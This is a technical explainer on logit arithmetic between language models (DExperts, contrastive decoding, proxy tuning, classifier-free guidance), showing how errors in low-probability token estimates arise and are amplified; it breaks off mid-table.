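# Why logit arithmetic between language models amplifies noise in low-probability tokens

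## What does it mean to add and subtract the predictions of language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next, and a sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Anyone with access to these probabilities can change them before the program picks. Logit arithmetic is a family of methods that add the log-probabilities of a second model to those of the first and subtract those of a third, using the difference between the second and third models to shift the first model's output in a desired direction.

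Since at least 2021, researchers have used the technique to make text more coherent, prevent insults, make a large model behave like a small fine-tuned one, and, more recently, expose rare misbehaviour. It doesn't require retraining the large model, and it can add little computation. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) estimates that subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a 65-billion-parameter one adds 3.25 per cent to the computation needed to run the larger model. The technique is unreliable for the many tokens to which every model gives a very low probability, because the difference between two models' log-probabilities for these tokens is mostly error.

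### Logits, softmax and nats

Suppose a language model has a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "cup", "mug" and "violin", and is predicting the next token after "She poured the tea into the". Its last layer produces one unnormalised score per token, called a logit. In this example the logits are 2, 1 and −3. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which add up to 10.16, so the probabilities are 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005.

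The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.32, −1.32 and −5.32. Each equals the logit minus 2.32, the logarithm of the sum, so the gaps between tokens are the same on both scales. These gaps are measured in nats. "Cup" is one nat above "mug", which makes it 2.72 times as probable, and five nats above "violin", which makes it 148 times as probable.

### The general rule

Call the model under steering the strong model, the one whose log-probabilities the program adds the guide, and the one whose log-probabilities it subtracts the reference. Write their probabilities for token *w*, given the text so far, as $p_S(w)$, $p_G(w)$ and $p_R(w)$. The combined score is

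$$s(w) = \log p_S(w) + \lambda\,[\log p_G(w) - \log p_R(w)],$$

and a softmax over these scores yields the distribution for the next token. The bracket is the log-ratio, and λ, the strength, sets how much it counts. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the softmax gives

$$\tilde p(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_S(w)\left(\frac{p_G(w)}{p_R(w)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Addition and subtraction of logarithms thus amount to multiplying the strong model's distribution by a density ratio, the quotient of two probabilities for the same outcome, raised to the power λ.

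Suppose the guide gives "cup", "mug" and "violin" probabilities of 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, and the reference gives them 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The ratios are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.25. At λ = 1 the probability of "mug" rises from 0.27 to 0.42, and that of "cup" falls from 0.73 to 0.58. At λ = 2 the program squares the ratios first, and "mug" becomes more likely than "cup", with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

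Combining logits gives the same distribution as combining log-probabilities. For each model, the two differ by a constant that is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. *DoubtLess* (2026), which shortens language models' reasoning by adding the logits of a "brief" version and subtracting those of a "verbose" one, gives this argument in an appendix and adds the effect of temperature. A sampler at temperature *T* divides all scores by *T* before the softmax, so the density ratio has the exponent λ/*T*. A low temperature therefore strengthens the steering along with the rest of the combined score.

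The constants cancel only if every token is treated the same way. *DoubtLess* deliberately makes an exception for two tokens, the marker that closes the reasoning and the one that ends the text. It restores their original logits after the combination, so the constants do not cancel for those two. Across 42,076 positions from six competition math problems, the difference between the constants was small, averaging −0.04 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11. But an exponent of 8.3 magnified it enough to change the two tokens' odds against all others by a median factor of 1.33, and by a factor between 0.54 and 3.58 at nine positions in ten.

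### Seven methods in one notation

The rule appears in its full form, with three different models, in work on toxic language. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with two fine-tuned copies. They trained the guide, their "expert", on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the reference, their "anti-expert", on comments that at least half the annotators had. They also tried a version without an expert, in which the strong model doubles as its own guide. Putting $p_G = p_S$ into the general rule gives

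$$s(w) = (1+\lambda)\log p_S(w) - \lambda \log p_R(w),$$

and this two-model form recurs under several names.

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning use the same three-model formula, with λ fixed at 1. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2, adds those of the 7-billion chat version and subtracts those of the 7-billion base version. The result approximates a 70-billion chat model without training one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum and notes that its terms can be grouped in two ways. Large model plus (tuned small model minus untuned small model) applies the effect of tuning to a large model, while tuned small model plus (large model minus untuned small model) applies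 the effect of scale to a small tuned one. Both groupings give identical numbers, so no experiment on the output can show which model is being steered. The models can come from different families, but they must share a vocabulary because their scores are added token by token.

Contrastive decoding uses two models of different sizes. The original version, introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), scored text by its log-probability under a large "expert" minus its log-probability under a small "amateur". This mixes the strength of the contrast with the overall scale of the scores, which the sampling temperature should control. To separate the two, O'Brien and Lewis used the two-model form above, usually with a strength of 0.5. As λ grows without limit, their version always picks the token with the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability, which is the original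 criterion.

The two remaining methods combine one model's predictions on two different inputs. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrowed from image generation the idea of running a model with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference. They weight the run with the prompt by γ and the run without it by 1 − γ, which is the two-model form with λ = γ − 1. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They also allowed the second run to use a "negative prompt", such as the same instructions without the rules, instead of no prompt.

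Logit-difference amplification compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath take the fine-tuned model's logits and add a multiple of the change that training made to them. They use this as a diagnostic, to see what the same change would do if it were larger.

| Method | Strong model | Guide | Reference | Weights | Net weight |
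|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | untuned model | model tuned on wanted text | model tuned on unwanted text | 1, λ, −λ | 1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | untuned model | itself | model tuned on unwanted text | 1 + λ, −λ | 1 |
| Emulated fine-tuning; proxy tuning | large untuned model | small tuned model | small untuned model | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| Contrastive decoding, 2022 | large model | itself | small model | 1, −1 | 0 |
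| Contrastive decoding, 2023 | large model | itself | small model | 1 + λ, −λ | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | model with prompt | itself | same model without prompt | 1 + λ, −λ | 1 |
| Logit-difference amplification | model after fine-tuning | itself | model before fine-tuning | 1 + λ, −λ | 1 |

The last column gives the net weight, the sum of the weights, which determines what a combination returns when all its models agree perfectly. A net weight of one returns the distribution they agree on, while a net weight of zero gives every token a score of zero, however probable it is. Li and colleagues give a real example. Their models split "unicorn" into two tokens, and after the first, both the expert and the amateur give the second a probability close to 0.99. The difference of the logarithms is 0.0006, lower than the score of many bad continuations. For their GPT-2 runs they also set the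 amateur's temperature to 0.5, which doubles its weight and brings the net weight to −1, so when the models agree, more probable tokens score lower. The original method needs a plausibility mask, which first removes every token whose probability under the expert is too low.

Strengths are hard to compare between methods because the effect on a token depends on the product of the strength, λ, and the log-ratio. A log-ratio of half a nat multiplies a token's probability by 1.65 before normalisation at strength 1, and by about 22,000 at strength 20. Liu and colleagues used 2.0 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to steer the sentiment of a text, while Mu and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1. Goodfire's experiments used strengths from 0.3 to 20. The experiment at 20 compared a model with a version of it after a small part of a training run, when the logits had barely moved. Aranguri and McGrath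 advise scaling the strength to the size of that movement.

### Why the ratio should carry information

All these methods rely on the assumption that whatever two models have in common will cancel in the ratio, leaving what the user wants more of. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two possible places. The small tuned model puts its probability on places, as the question requires, but does not identify the right city. Dividing the tuned model's distribution by the untuned model's gives a factor that favours places over years without favouring either place. The large untuned model identifies the right city but does not keep to the question. Multiplying its distribution by the factor gives the correct answer.

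Li and colleagues motivate contrastive decoding by observing that large models sometimes repeat themselves, drift off topic and contradict themselves, but small models do so more often. In their example, the large model, called the expert, gives much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text, and only 0.1 to "1961", which would add a new and correct fact. The small model, called the amateur, gives the repeated words even more weight, so subtracting its predictions from the expert's puts "1961" ahead. They also interpret the method using pragmatics, the study of how speakers use language in context. In this interpretation, the expert is a knowledgeable speaker, the amateur is a less informed listener, and good text is what the speaker finds likely and the listener could not have guessed.

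The same passage concedes that small models are also right about a great deal, including grammar and common sense, and that subtraction penalises those correct predictions too. The arithmetic can't separate the errors two models share from the things both get right. Subtraction is safest when the models differ in one known respect, as a model and its own fine-tuned version do, and less safe when they differ in size and hence in almost everything. For example, when Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning to steer large Llama 2 models with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in Python code, the combination usually did no better than the small specialist alone. They guess that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised.

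### The ratio as an implicit reward

For fine-tuned models there is a derivation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its responses earn a high reward, and the usual objective charges a price for moving away from the starting point. Write $p_R(y \mid x)$ for the starting model's probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

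$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_R).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p_R(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from *p*. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise; β is the price per nat. To solve the problem, define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model,

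$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_R(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on *p*. The first is never positive and reaches zero only at $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

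$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. The log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its starting point is the reward that the fine-tuned model maximises, up to the factor β and a constant for each prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues stress that this holds for any fine-tuned model, including one that never went through reinforcement learning. That generality is also a reason for caution. Any distribution equals another one multiplied by the ratio of the two, and calling the logarithm of that ratio an implicit reward does not make it a good reward, or an accurate record of what the trainers intended. The substantive assumption comes one step later, when emulated fine-tuning takes the reward implicit in a pair of small models and applies it to a large one:

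$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_S(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_G(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

If the strong model and the reference are the same, they cancel, leaving only the guide. If they differ, the formula relies on the small pair's scores remaining valid for responses that only the large model would write. The derivation doesn't justify this assumption, so support for it has to come from experiments.

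*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) presents a method for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from models already trained on other rewards. It notes that multiplying the log-ratio by a strength is equivalent, for whole responses, to dividing β, the penalty for departing from the starting model, by that strength. A strength of 2 therefore emulates a training run with half the penalty. The same holds for logit-difference amplification, whose weights of 1 + λ on the trained model and −λ on the untrained one amount to the untrained model times the ratio to the power 1 + λ, so λ = 20 corresponds to the original training with one twenty-first of the penalty. The rule also extends to several guides. When a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its optimal model is the common starting model multiplied by each guide's ratio to the power of its weight, and the net weight across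 all the models remains one. Hamidieh and colleagues add that the equality is exact only if every guide is the true optimum for its reward, which training with finite models rarely achieves.

One can tell the same story in Bayesian terms, as Korbak and colleagues did in 2022 for reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. Classifier-free guidance makes the reading concrete. Let *c* be the prompt and *h* the text written so far. By Bayes' rule,

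$$\frac{p(w \mid h, c)}{p(w \mid h)} = \frac{p(c \mid h, w)}{p(c \mid h)},$$

and the denominator on the right is the same for every *w*. The ratio therefore measures how well the text, with *w* added, would identify the prompt it came from. It does the work of a classifier that nobody trained, hence the name. With γ = 1 the evidence counts once and the model writes as usual; with γ = 2 it counts twice. Bayes' rule, though, relates probabilities from a single joint distribution, and a network that runs once with a prompt and once without need not supply two consistent halves of one. Common additions loosen the connection further: Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the plausibility mask in their version departs from the probabilistic interpretation.

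### Whole texts and single tokens

The derivation concerns whole responses, while the programs work token by token. The two do not quite match. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the product of $p_S$ and the ratio does break up neatly into one factor per token. The normaliser does not. The exact distribution divides by a single number $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible text, which no one can compute. A decoder divides at each step *t* by a local normaliser instead,

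$$Z_t = \sum_{w} p_S(w)\left(\frac{p_G(w)}{p_R(w)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

with all probabilities conditional on the text so far. The two distributions are therefore not identical in general, as Hamidieh and colleagues point out for their own decoder. Dividing one by the other gives the exact relation

$$p_{\text{whole text}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{token by token}}(y \mid x)\,\times\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z(x)}.$$

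The local normaliser is the average, under the strong model, of the ratio raised to the power λ. It is larger after openings that leave room for high-ratio continuations than after openings that don't. The exact distribution reflects this difference from the first token on. The token-by-token decoder removes it by dividing by the normaliser at every step, so its choice of each token doesn't depend on what can follow.

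*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under the constraint that exactly one of them is 1. The constraint acts like a density ratio that is 1 for permitted digits and 0 for forbidden ones. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of one third. When the constraint is applied token by token, the first digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because both can still lead to a valid string. After a 1, the remaining digits must be 0, so 100 gets a probability of one half, while 001 and 010 get one quarter each. The relation above corrects this by multiplying each string's probability by the product of its local normalisers, which is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for each of the others. Every string then comes to 1/8,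 and dividing by the total of 3/8 gives each a probability of one third.

How much this matters for real text depends on how much the local normalisers vary between paths. If they do not depend on the path, the two distributions coincide. For example, when the strong model equals the reference and λ = 1, every $Z_t$ is 1. Emulated fine-tuning across model sizes does not guarantee path-independent normalisers, and Mitchell and colleagues describe their decoder as an approximation. Sanchez and colleagues move from whole texts to tokens without tracking the normalisers.

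Some evidence suggests that the effect can be small. Hamidieh and colleagues decode token by token, and with guides trained on reward models their combinations still achieve 0.78 to 1.08 times the reward gain from actually training on the combined reward. This evidence is indirect because it does not separate the normalisers from other sources of error. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a more direct test, using a decoder that multiplies the answer distributions one model produces after several different lines of reasoning. The correction keeps several candidate answers at once, weights each by the local normalisers that the decoder dropped, and discards those with low weight as it goes. This mostly changed the surface form of the answers and did not affect task performance. Both results come from combining closely related distributions, from models fine-tuned from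 one starting point in the first case and from a single model in the second. Neither involves subtracting a small amateur from a model many times its size, where the ratios, and therefore the normalisers, can vary more.

The original contrastive decoding largely avoids this problem because it does not sample. Li and colleagues use beam search, keeping the five best partial texts at each step and ranking them by the sum of their raw scores. This sum includes no local normalisers and is exactly the log-ratio of the whole text, so the method is approximate only because it follows just five candidates. According to *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), users now typically treat the contrastive scores as logits of a new distribution and sample the next token from it, which brings back the local normalisers and gives every token left in the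 candidate pool some chance of selection.

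## Why are a model's probabilities for unlikely tokens unreliable?

A language model's vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more, so most of its next-token probabilities are tiny. Training constrains these small values only loosely, because the probability of a very unlikely token can be wrong by a factor of thousands with almost no effect on the training loss. The model's design, training data and later tuning also push these probabilities away from their correct values.

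### What the training loss charges for an error

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context token *w* has true probability $p(w)$ and the model gives it $p(w)e^{\delta(w)}$. Then δ is the model's error in nats, positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. The loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is $-\sum_w p(w)\,\delta(w)$. Because both distributions add up to one, $\sum_w p(w)(e^{\delta(w)}-1)$ is zero, and adding it changes nothing:

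$$\text{added loss} = \sum_w p(w)\left[e^{\delta(w)} - 1 - \delta(w)\right].$$

The bracketed expression is never negative, so the added loss is a sum of nonnegative contributions, one per token. If the model's probability is wrong for only one unlikely token, the other probabilities change very slightly to keep the total at 1, and the added loss is about $p(e^{\delta}-1-\delta)$.

If a token's true probability is 10⁻⁹, overestimating it by 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000, adds about 2×10⁻⁵ nats to the loss in that context, and underestimating it by 10 nats adds about 9×10⁻⁹ nats. For a token with a true probability of 0.1, the same underestimate would add about 0.9 nats, a hundred million times as much.

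Overestimates raise the loss more than underestimates because they take probability from other tokens. The increase is close to the amount taken, which grows exponentially with δ. An underestimate raises the loss only in proportion to its size, so even an error of 100 nats on this token would add just 10⁻⁷. This is a problem for logit arithmetic because the reference's probability is the denominator of the density ratio, and the errors that barely raise the loss are the ones that make the denominator too small.

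The loss penalties for misestimating unlikely tokens add up over the tail. If 50,000 tokens each have a true probability of 10⁻⁹, overestimating all of them by 5 nats adds about 0.007 nats to the loss, while underestimating all of them by 10 nats adds less than 0.0005. Training therefore somewhat constrains the tail's total probability, but it constrains much less how that probability is distributed among the tail's tokens.

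Training updates also do little to correct errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the model's probability for that token, minus one if the token came next. On average the slope is $p e^{\delta} - p$, where $p$ is the token's true probability and $\delta$ is the model's error in log-probability. For the token above, with $p = 10^{-9}$, an overestimate of 10 nats produces an average downward push of 2×10⁻⁵ on the logit, while an underestimate produces an average upward push of at most 10⁻⁹. The upward push comes from about one large correction per billion visits to the context.

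### Too few observations

If a model learned by counting, it would need to see a token about 100 times in a given context to estimate its log-probability there to within 0.1 nats. The context would have to occur about 1,000 times for a token with a probability of 0.1, and about 100 billion times for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹. No context longer than a few words occurs even a billion times in a training corpus of trillions of tokens.

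Neural models can generalise to tokens they haven't seen in a particular context. If "house" has appeared there, a model can infer that "home" might too. But the inference depends on randomness in training as well as on the data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied several models from Pythia, a public research series, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, and measured the divergence between their predictions on 4,662 tokens of text. When the next token was rare, the versions' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, when they were all nearly uniform, even though the models' loss had fallen steadily.

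This is indirect evidence about the tail, because the divergence weights each token by its probability and so mostly reflects differences on likely tokens. When Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions by the next token's surprisal under the trained model, the divergence was low for very predictable tokens but similar from 1 bit to more than 8 bits. A token's rarity in the corpus seems to matter more than its improbability in context. Larger models also converged again faster late in training, and the largest one tested was small by current standards.

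### Hedging against surprises

Training favors giving some probability to a token that the model cannot rule out. Suppose the model cannot distinguish 1,000 similar contexts, and a token has a probability of 0.001 in one of them and 10⁻⁹ in the others. The single prediction with the lowest average loss is the average probability, about 10⁻⁶. Even this optimal prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1,000 in every context. Its log-probability is 6.9 nats too high in 999 of them and 6.9 nats too low in the remaining one.

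Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turn this hedging into a general account of the tail. They treat a language model as a mixture,

$$p_{\text{model}}(w) = (1-\mu)\,p_{\text{true}}(w) + \mu\,u(w),$$

where *u* is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary and μ is small. The uniform part protects the model from the huge loss it would incur if a word it considered impossible came up. They suggest that training on each text only once encourages this, because every update then uses text the model has not seen. Older language models, which counted short word sequences, needed explicit smoothing of this kind, since nearly all their counts were zero.

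A little smoothing can greatly inflate the probabilities of unlikely tokens. With μ at 1 per cent and a vocabulary of 50,000, the uniform part gives every token a probability of at least about 2×10⁻⁷. If a token's probability should be 10⁻⁹, its log-probability is then 5.3 nats too high, yet the mixture adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss. With μ at 20 per cent, the most that Hewitt and colleagues allow in an example, the error would be 8.3 nats.

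They acknowledge that the account is idealised. It assumes that smoothing is weaker where many continuations are plausible, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. It also doesn't explain large underestimates. In such a mixture the model's probability can never fall below $(1-\mu)$ times the true one, so underestimates stay below 0.01 nats at μ = 1 per cent and below 0.23 at 20 per cent. If smoothing were the only source of error, denominators would be too large in the tail and hardly ever too small. The averaging example shows that uncertainty can produce far larger underestimates.

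### The softmax bottleneck

The last layer is another source of error. A model encodes a text as a hidden state **h**, a list of *d* numbers, and multiplies this by a fixed matrix *W* with one row per token to get the logits. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 50,257 tokens but only 1,600 numbers in its hidden state, so it cannot set all its logits independently.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, build on earlier work that named this limit the softmax bottleneck. Imagine a table of log-probabilities with a row for every token and a column for every context. The model's version of it is

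$$A_{\text{model}} = WH - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{z}^{\top},$$

where *H* holds the hidden states side by side, **1** is a column of ones and **z** lists the logarithm of the softmax sum for each context. The rank of a table is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. *WH* has a rank of at most *d*, and the second term, whose rows are all identical, adds at most one. The model's table therefore has a rank of at most *d* + 1, while the true one could have a rank as high as the number of tokens. If it exceeds *d* + 1, no choice of parameters makes all the log-probabilities correct. The total squared error is at least the sum of the squares of the true table's singular values from number *d* + 2 onwards, singular values being the sizes of its independent components in descending order.

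The loss determines where this unavoidable error ends up. For a given context, the best hidden state is the one at which the slope of the loss is zero, and that condition is

$$W^{\top} p_{\text{model}} = W^{\top} p_{\text{true}}.$$

These are *d* equations, each requiring one weighted sum of probabilities to be correct. A token contributes to each sum in proportion to its probability, so raising that probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ hardly changes the sums, although it raises the log-probability by 4.6 nats. The equations can therefore hold almost exactly while the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens are far off. The order of these tokens is also unreliable. If the bottleneck has put an implausible token above a plausible one, no probability cutoff can remove the first and keep the second.

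Finlayson and colleagues also find that overestimates in log-probability have no upper limit, because some continuations may have a true probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. An underestimate cannot exceed the distance between zero and the lowest log-probability the model gives. They use a limit on underestimates to derive a guarantee for methods that discard tokens below a threshold. It is unknown how much of the tail's error comes from the bottleneck. The claim that the true table has a high rank is a hypothesis, and Finlayson and colleagues expect overestimates to have many causes.

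### Tokens barely seen in training

Developers usually choose a model's vocabulary before training it, often from a different sample of text, so some tokens hardly occur in the training data. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to detect these under-trained tokens automatically.

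Each training update moves a token's row of *W* in proportion to the current hidden state. If the token came next, the row moves toward the hidden state, scaled by one minus the token's probability. Otherwise it moves away, scaled by the probability. The row of a token that never comes next therefore gets only small pushes away from hidden states, and these soon become negligible as the token's probability falls. The row ends up as a mixture of its random starting value and a push that is roughly the same for all such tokens. The softmax still turns the product of this row and a new hidden state into a probability, but that product contains almost no evidence about whether the token fits the context.

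### How preference tuning distorts the tail

Fine-tuning can move tail probabilities much further than the original training would. In preference tuning, developers train a model on responses that people or other models have ranked. The loss depends on the differences between the responses' scores, so shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change it.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that this freedom has a large effect in practice. During tuning, the final hidden states drift by a vector that is nearly the same for all prompts, positions and responses. In four models, this shared offset alone lowered the scores of both better and worse responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. The last layer multiplies the offset by *W*, so some tokens gain probability at the expense of others whatever the text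 is about.

In the worst cases, a low-probability token takes over the model's output. *ECHO* reports training Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of responses about driving, ranked by how serious their consequences would be. The tuned model put the best response first in 99.5 per cent of unseen lists, but the text it generated had degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token that the untuned model had ranked deep in the tail. Across models, the tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 nats below the ones the untuned model preferred, and even a 17-nat gap makes a token about 24 million times less likely. Adding the learned offset to an untuned model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not, which is good evidence that the offset is the cause. Many of the worst cases involved under-trained tokens, which *ECHO* describes as the path of least resistance.

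Collapse is the most extreme outcome, and whether it happens depends on the loss. It occurred in 14 of 17 base models under a loss that ranks responses by average log-probability per token. Standard direct preference optimisation also produced an offset, but it favoured no single token strongly, and text generation stayed intact. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ranking, produced an offset that raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. An increase of that size is harmless for ordinary writing, but it can multiply a token's unnormalised weight by 30 for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the tuning. When such a model is used as a guide, the probabilities in its tail reflect these by-products as well as what the tuning was meant to teach.

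### Measurements of numerical noise

Nobody knows the true probability of a rare continuation, so the errors described so far are hard to measure. But one can compute the same model's probabilities with two different programs and compare the results. Researchers started doing this because reinforcement learning systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate text quickly and another to train on it. Both programs use the same parameters, but they round at different points and add numbers in different orders, which affects the result in computer arithmetic.

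Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, made the most detailed comparison. They scored about 12 million generated tokens with both engines, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The typical gap between the two log-probabilities depended strongly on how probable the token was:

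| Probability of the token | Tokens compared | Median absolute deviation of the log-probability gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 2.8 million | 0.115 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.3 million | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.0 million | 0.0064 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 1.5 million | 0.00068 |
| above 0.999 | 3.6 million | 0.00001 |

The underlying disturbance is almost the same in every row when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Yu and colleagues found that the typical gap on that scale stayed between 0.16 and 0.29 across the whole range. A small disturbance in log-odds changes the log-probability by about $(1-p)$ times as much, so the softmax shrinks it when a token is nearly certain and leaves it almost unchanged when a token is unlikely. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Ant Group, saw this effect in practice when a fixed limit on the ratio between the engines' probabilities excluded too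 many low-probability tokens from training.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a matching bound in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. If no logit differs by more than $e$ between the engines, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2e(1-p)$. This caps the divergence in the tail at $2e$, although they call it unbounded. Numerical noise therefore levels off as tokens become rarer, unlike the statistical errors, which have no such ceiling.

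The height of the plateau depends on the architecture. Yu and colleagues compared the 256 highest-ranked tokens at each of 6,000 positions. In a dense model, where every token passes through the whole network, the gaps between the engines had a standard deviation of 0.08 nats and never exceeded 1 nat. In the mixture-of-experts model, the standard deviation was 0.34 nats, about one gap in ten exceeded half a nat, and the largest was 10.5 nats. Small rounding differences can change which sub-networks a token goes through, and the engines used the same ones in all 24 layers at only 8 per cent of positions. Gaps were wider where the sub-networks used differed more, but even where they all matched, the gaps were three times as wide as in the dense model. The comparison does not reach the deep tail, because it covers only 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000.

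The software almost certainly causes these gaps. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes an inference engine that uses the same code as the training engine and a fixed order of operations, and its log-probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. With ordinary engines, the average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1 nat, and the two engines occasionally gave different tokens the highest probability. Much of the noise comes from BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can shift a logit in that range by up to about 0.06. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw the inference engine's probabilities cluster in bands and traced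 this to its limited precision.

It is less clear whether the noise changes as a model trains. In the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Dong and colleagues trained, the discrepancy grew over hundreds of updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated numerical differences from those caused by generating text with outdated parameters, and found that the numerical differences stayed roughly constant. Both results may be right, because the second study used dense models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and trained them for only 40 steps.

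Sampling also turns random noise into a systematic error. Tail tokens whose probabilities are too high by chance are more likely to be picked, so overestimated tokens are overrepresented among those sampled. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* shows that if logit errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the most likely overestimate of a sampled tail token is between σ² and 2σ² nats. That is 0.11 to 0.23 nats for the mixture-of-experts model above and less than 0.02 for the dense one. Because the effect grows with the square of the noise, it would matter far more for the larger errors that come from scarce data and hedging. If those had a standard deviation of 2 nats, a sampled tail token would typically be overestimated by at least 4 nats, a factor of about 55.

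## Why does taking the ratio of two models magnify these errors?

Logit arithmetic multiplies each model's errors by the same weight as its predictions. At strength 3, an error of one nat in the reference becomes an error of three nats in the combined score, which changes the token's unnormalized probability by a factor of about 20. The total error depends on the weights and on whether the models err in the same direction.

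### How the errors add up

Suppose that each model's log-probability for a tail token has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 the models always err by the same amount in the same direction, and at ρ = 0 their errors are unrelated. If the combination gives model *i* the weight $w_i$, the variance of its error is

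$$\sigma^2\Big[\rho\,\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i\big)^2 + (1-\rho)\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2\Big].$$

We can split each model's error into a part common to all the models, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each model, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part appears in every term, so it is multiplied by the sum of the signed weights. The specific parts are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Squaring removes the minus sign, so subtracting an independent error adds as much variance as adding it.

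The two-model form has weights 1 + λ and −λ, which gives

$$\sigma^2\big[(1+\lambda)^2+\lambda^2-2\rho\lambda(1+\lambda)\big] = \sigma^2\big[1+2(1-\rho)\lambda(1+\lambda)\big].$$

At λ = 1, the variance of the combined error is 5σ² if the two models' errors are independent and 1.4σ² if their correlation is ρ = 0.9. The table shows the standard deviation of the combined error as a multiple of the standard deviation of one model's error.

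| Strength λ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
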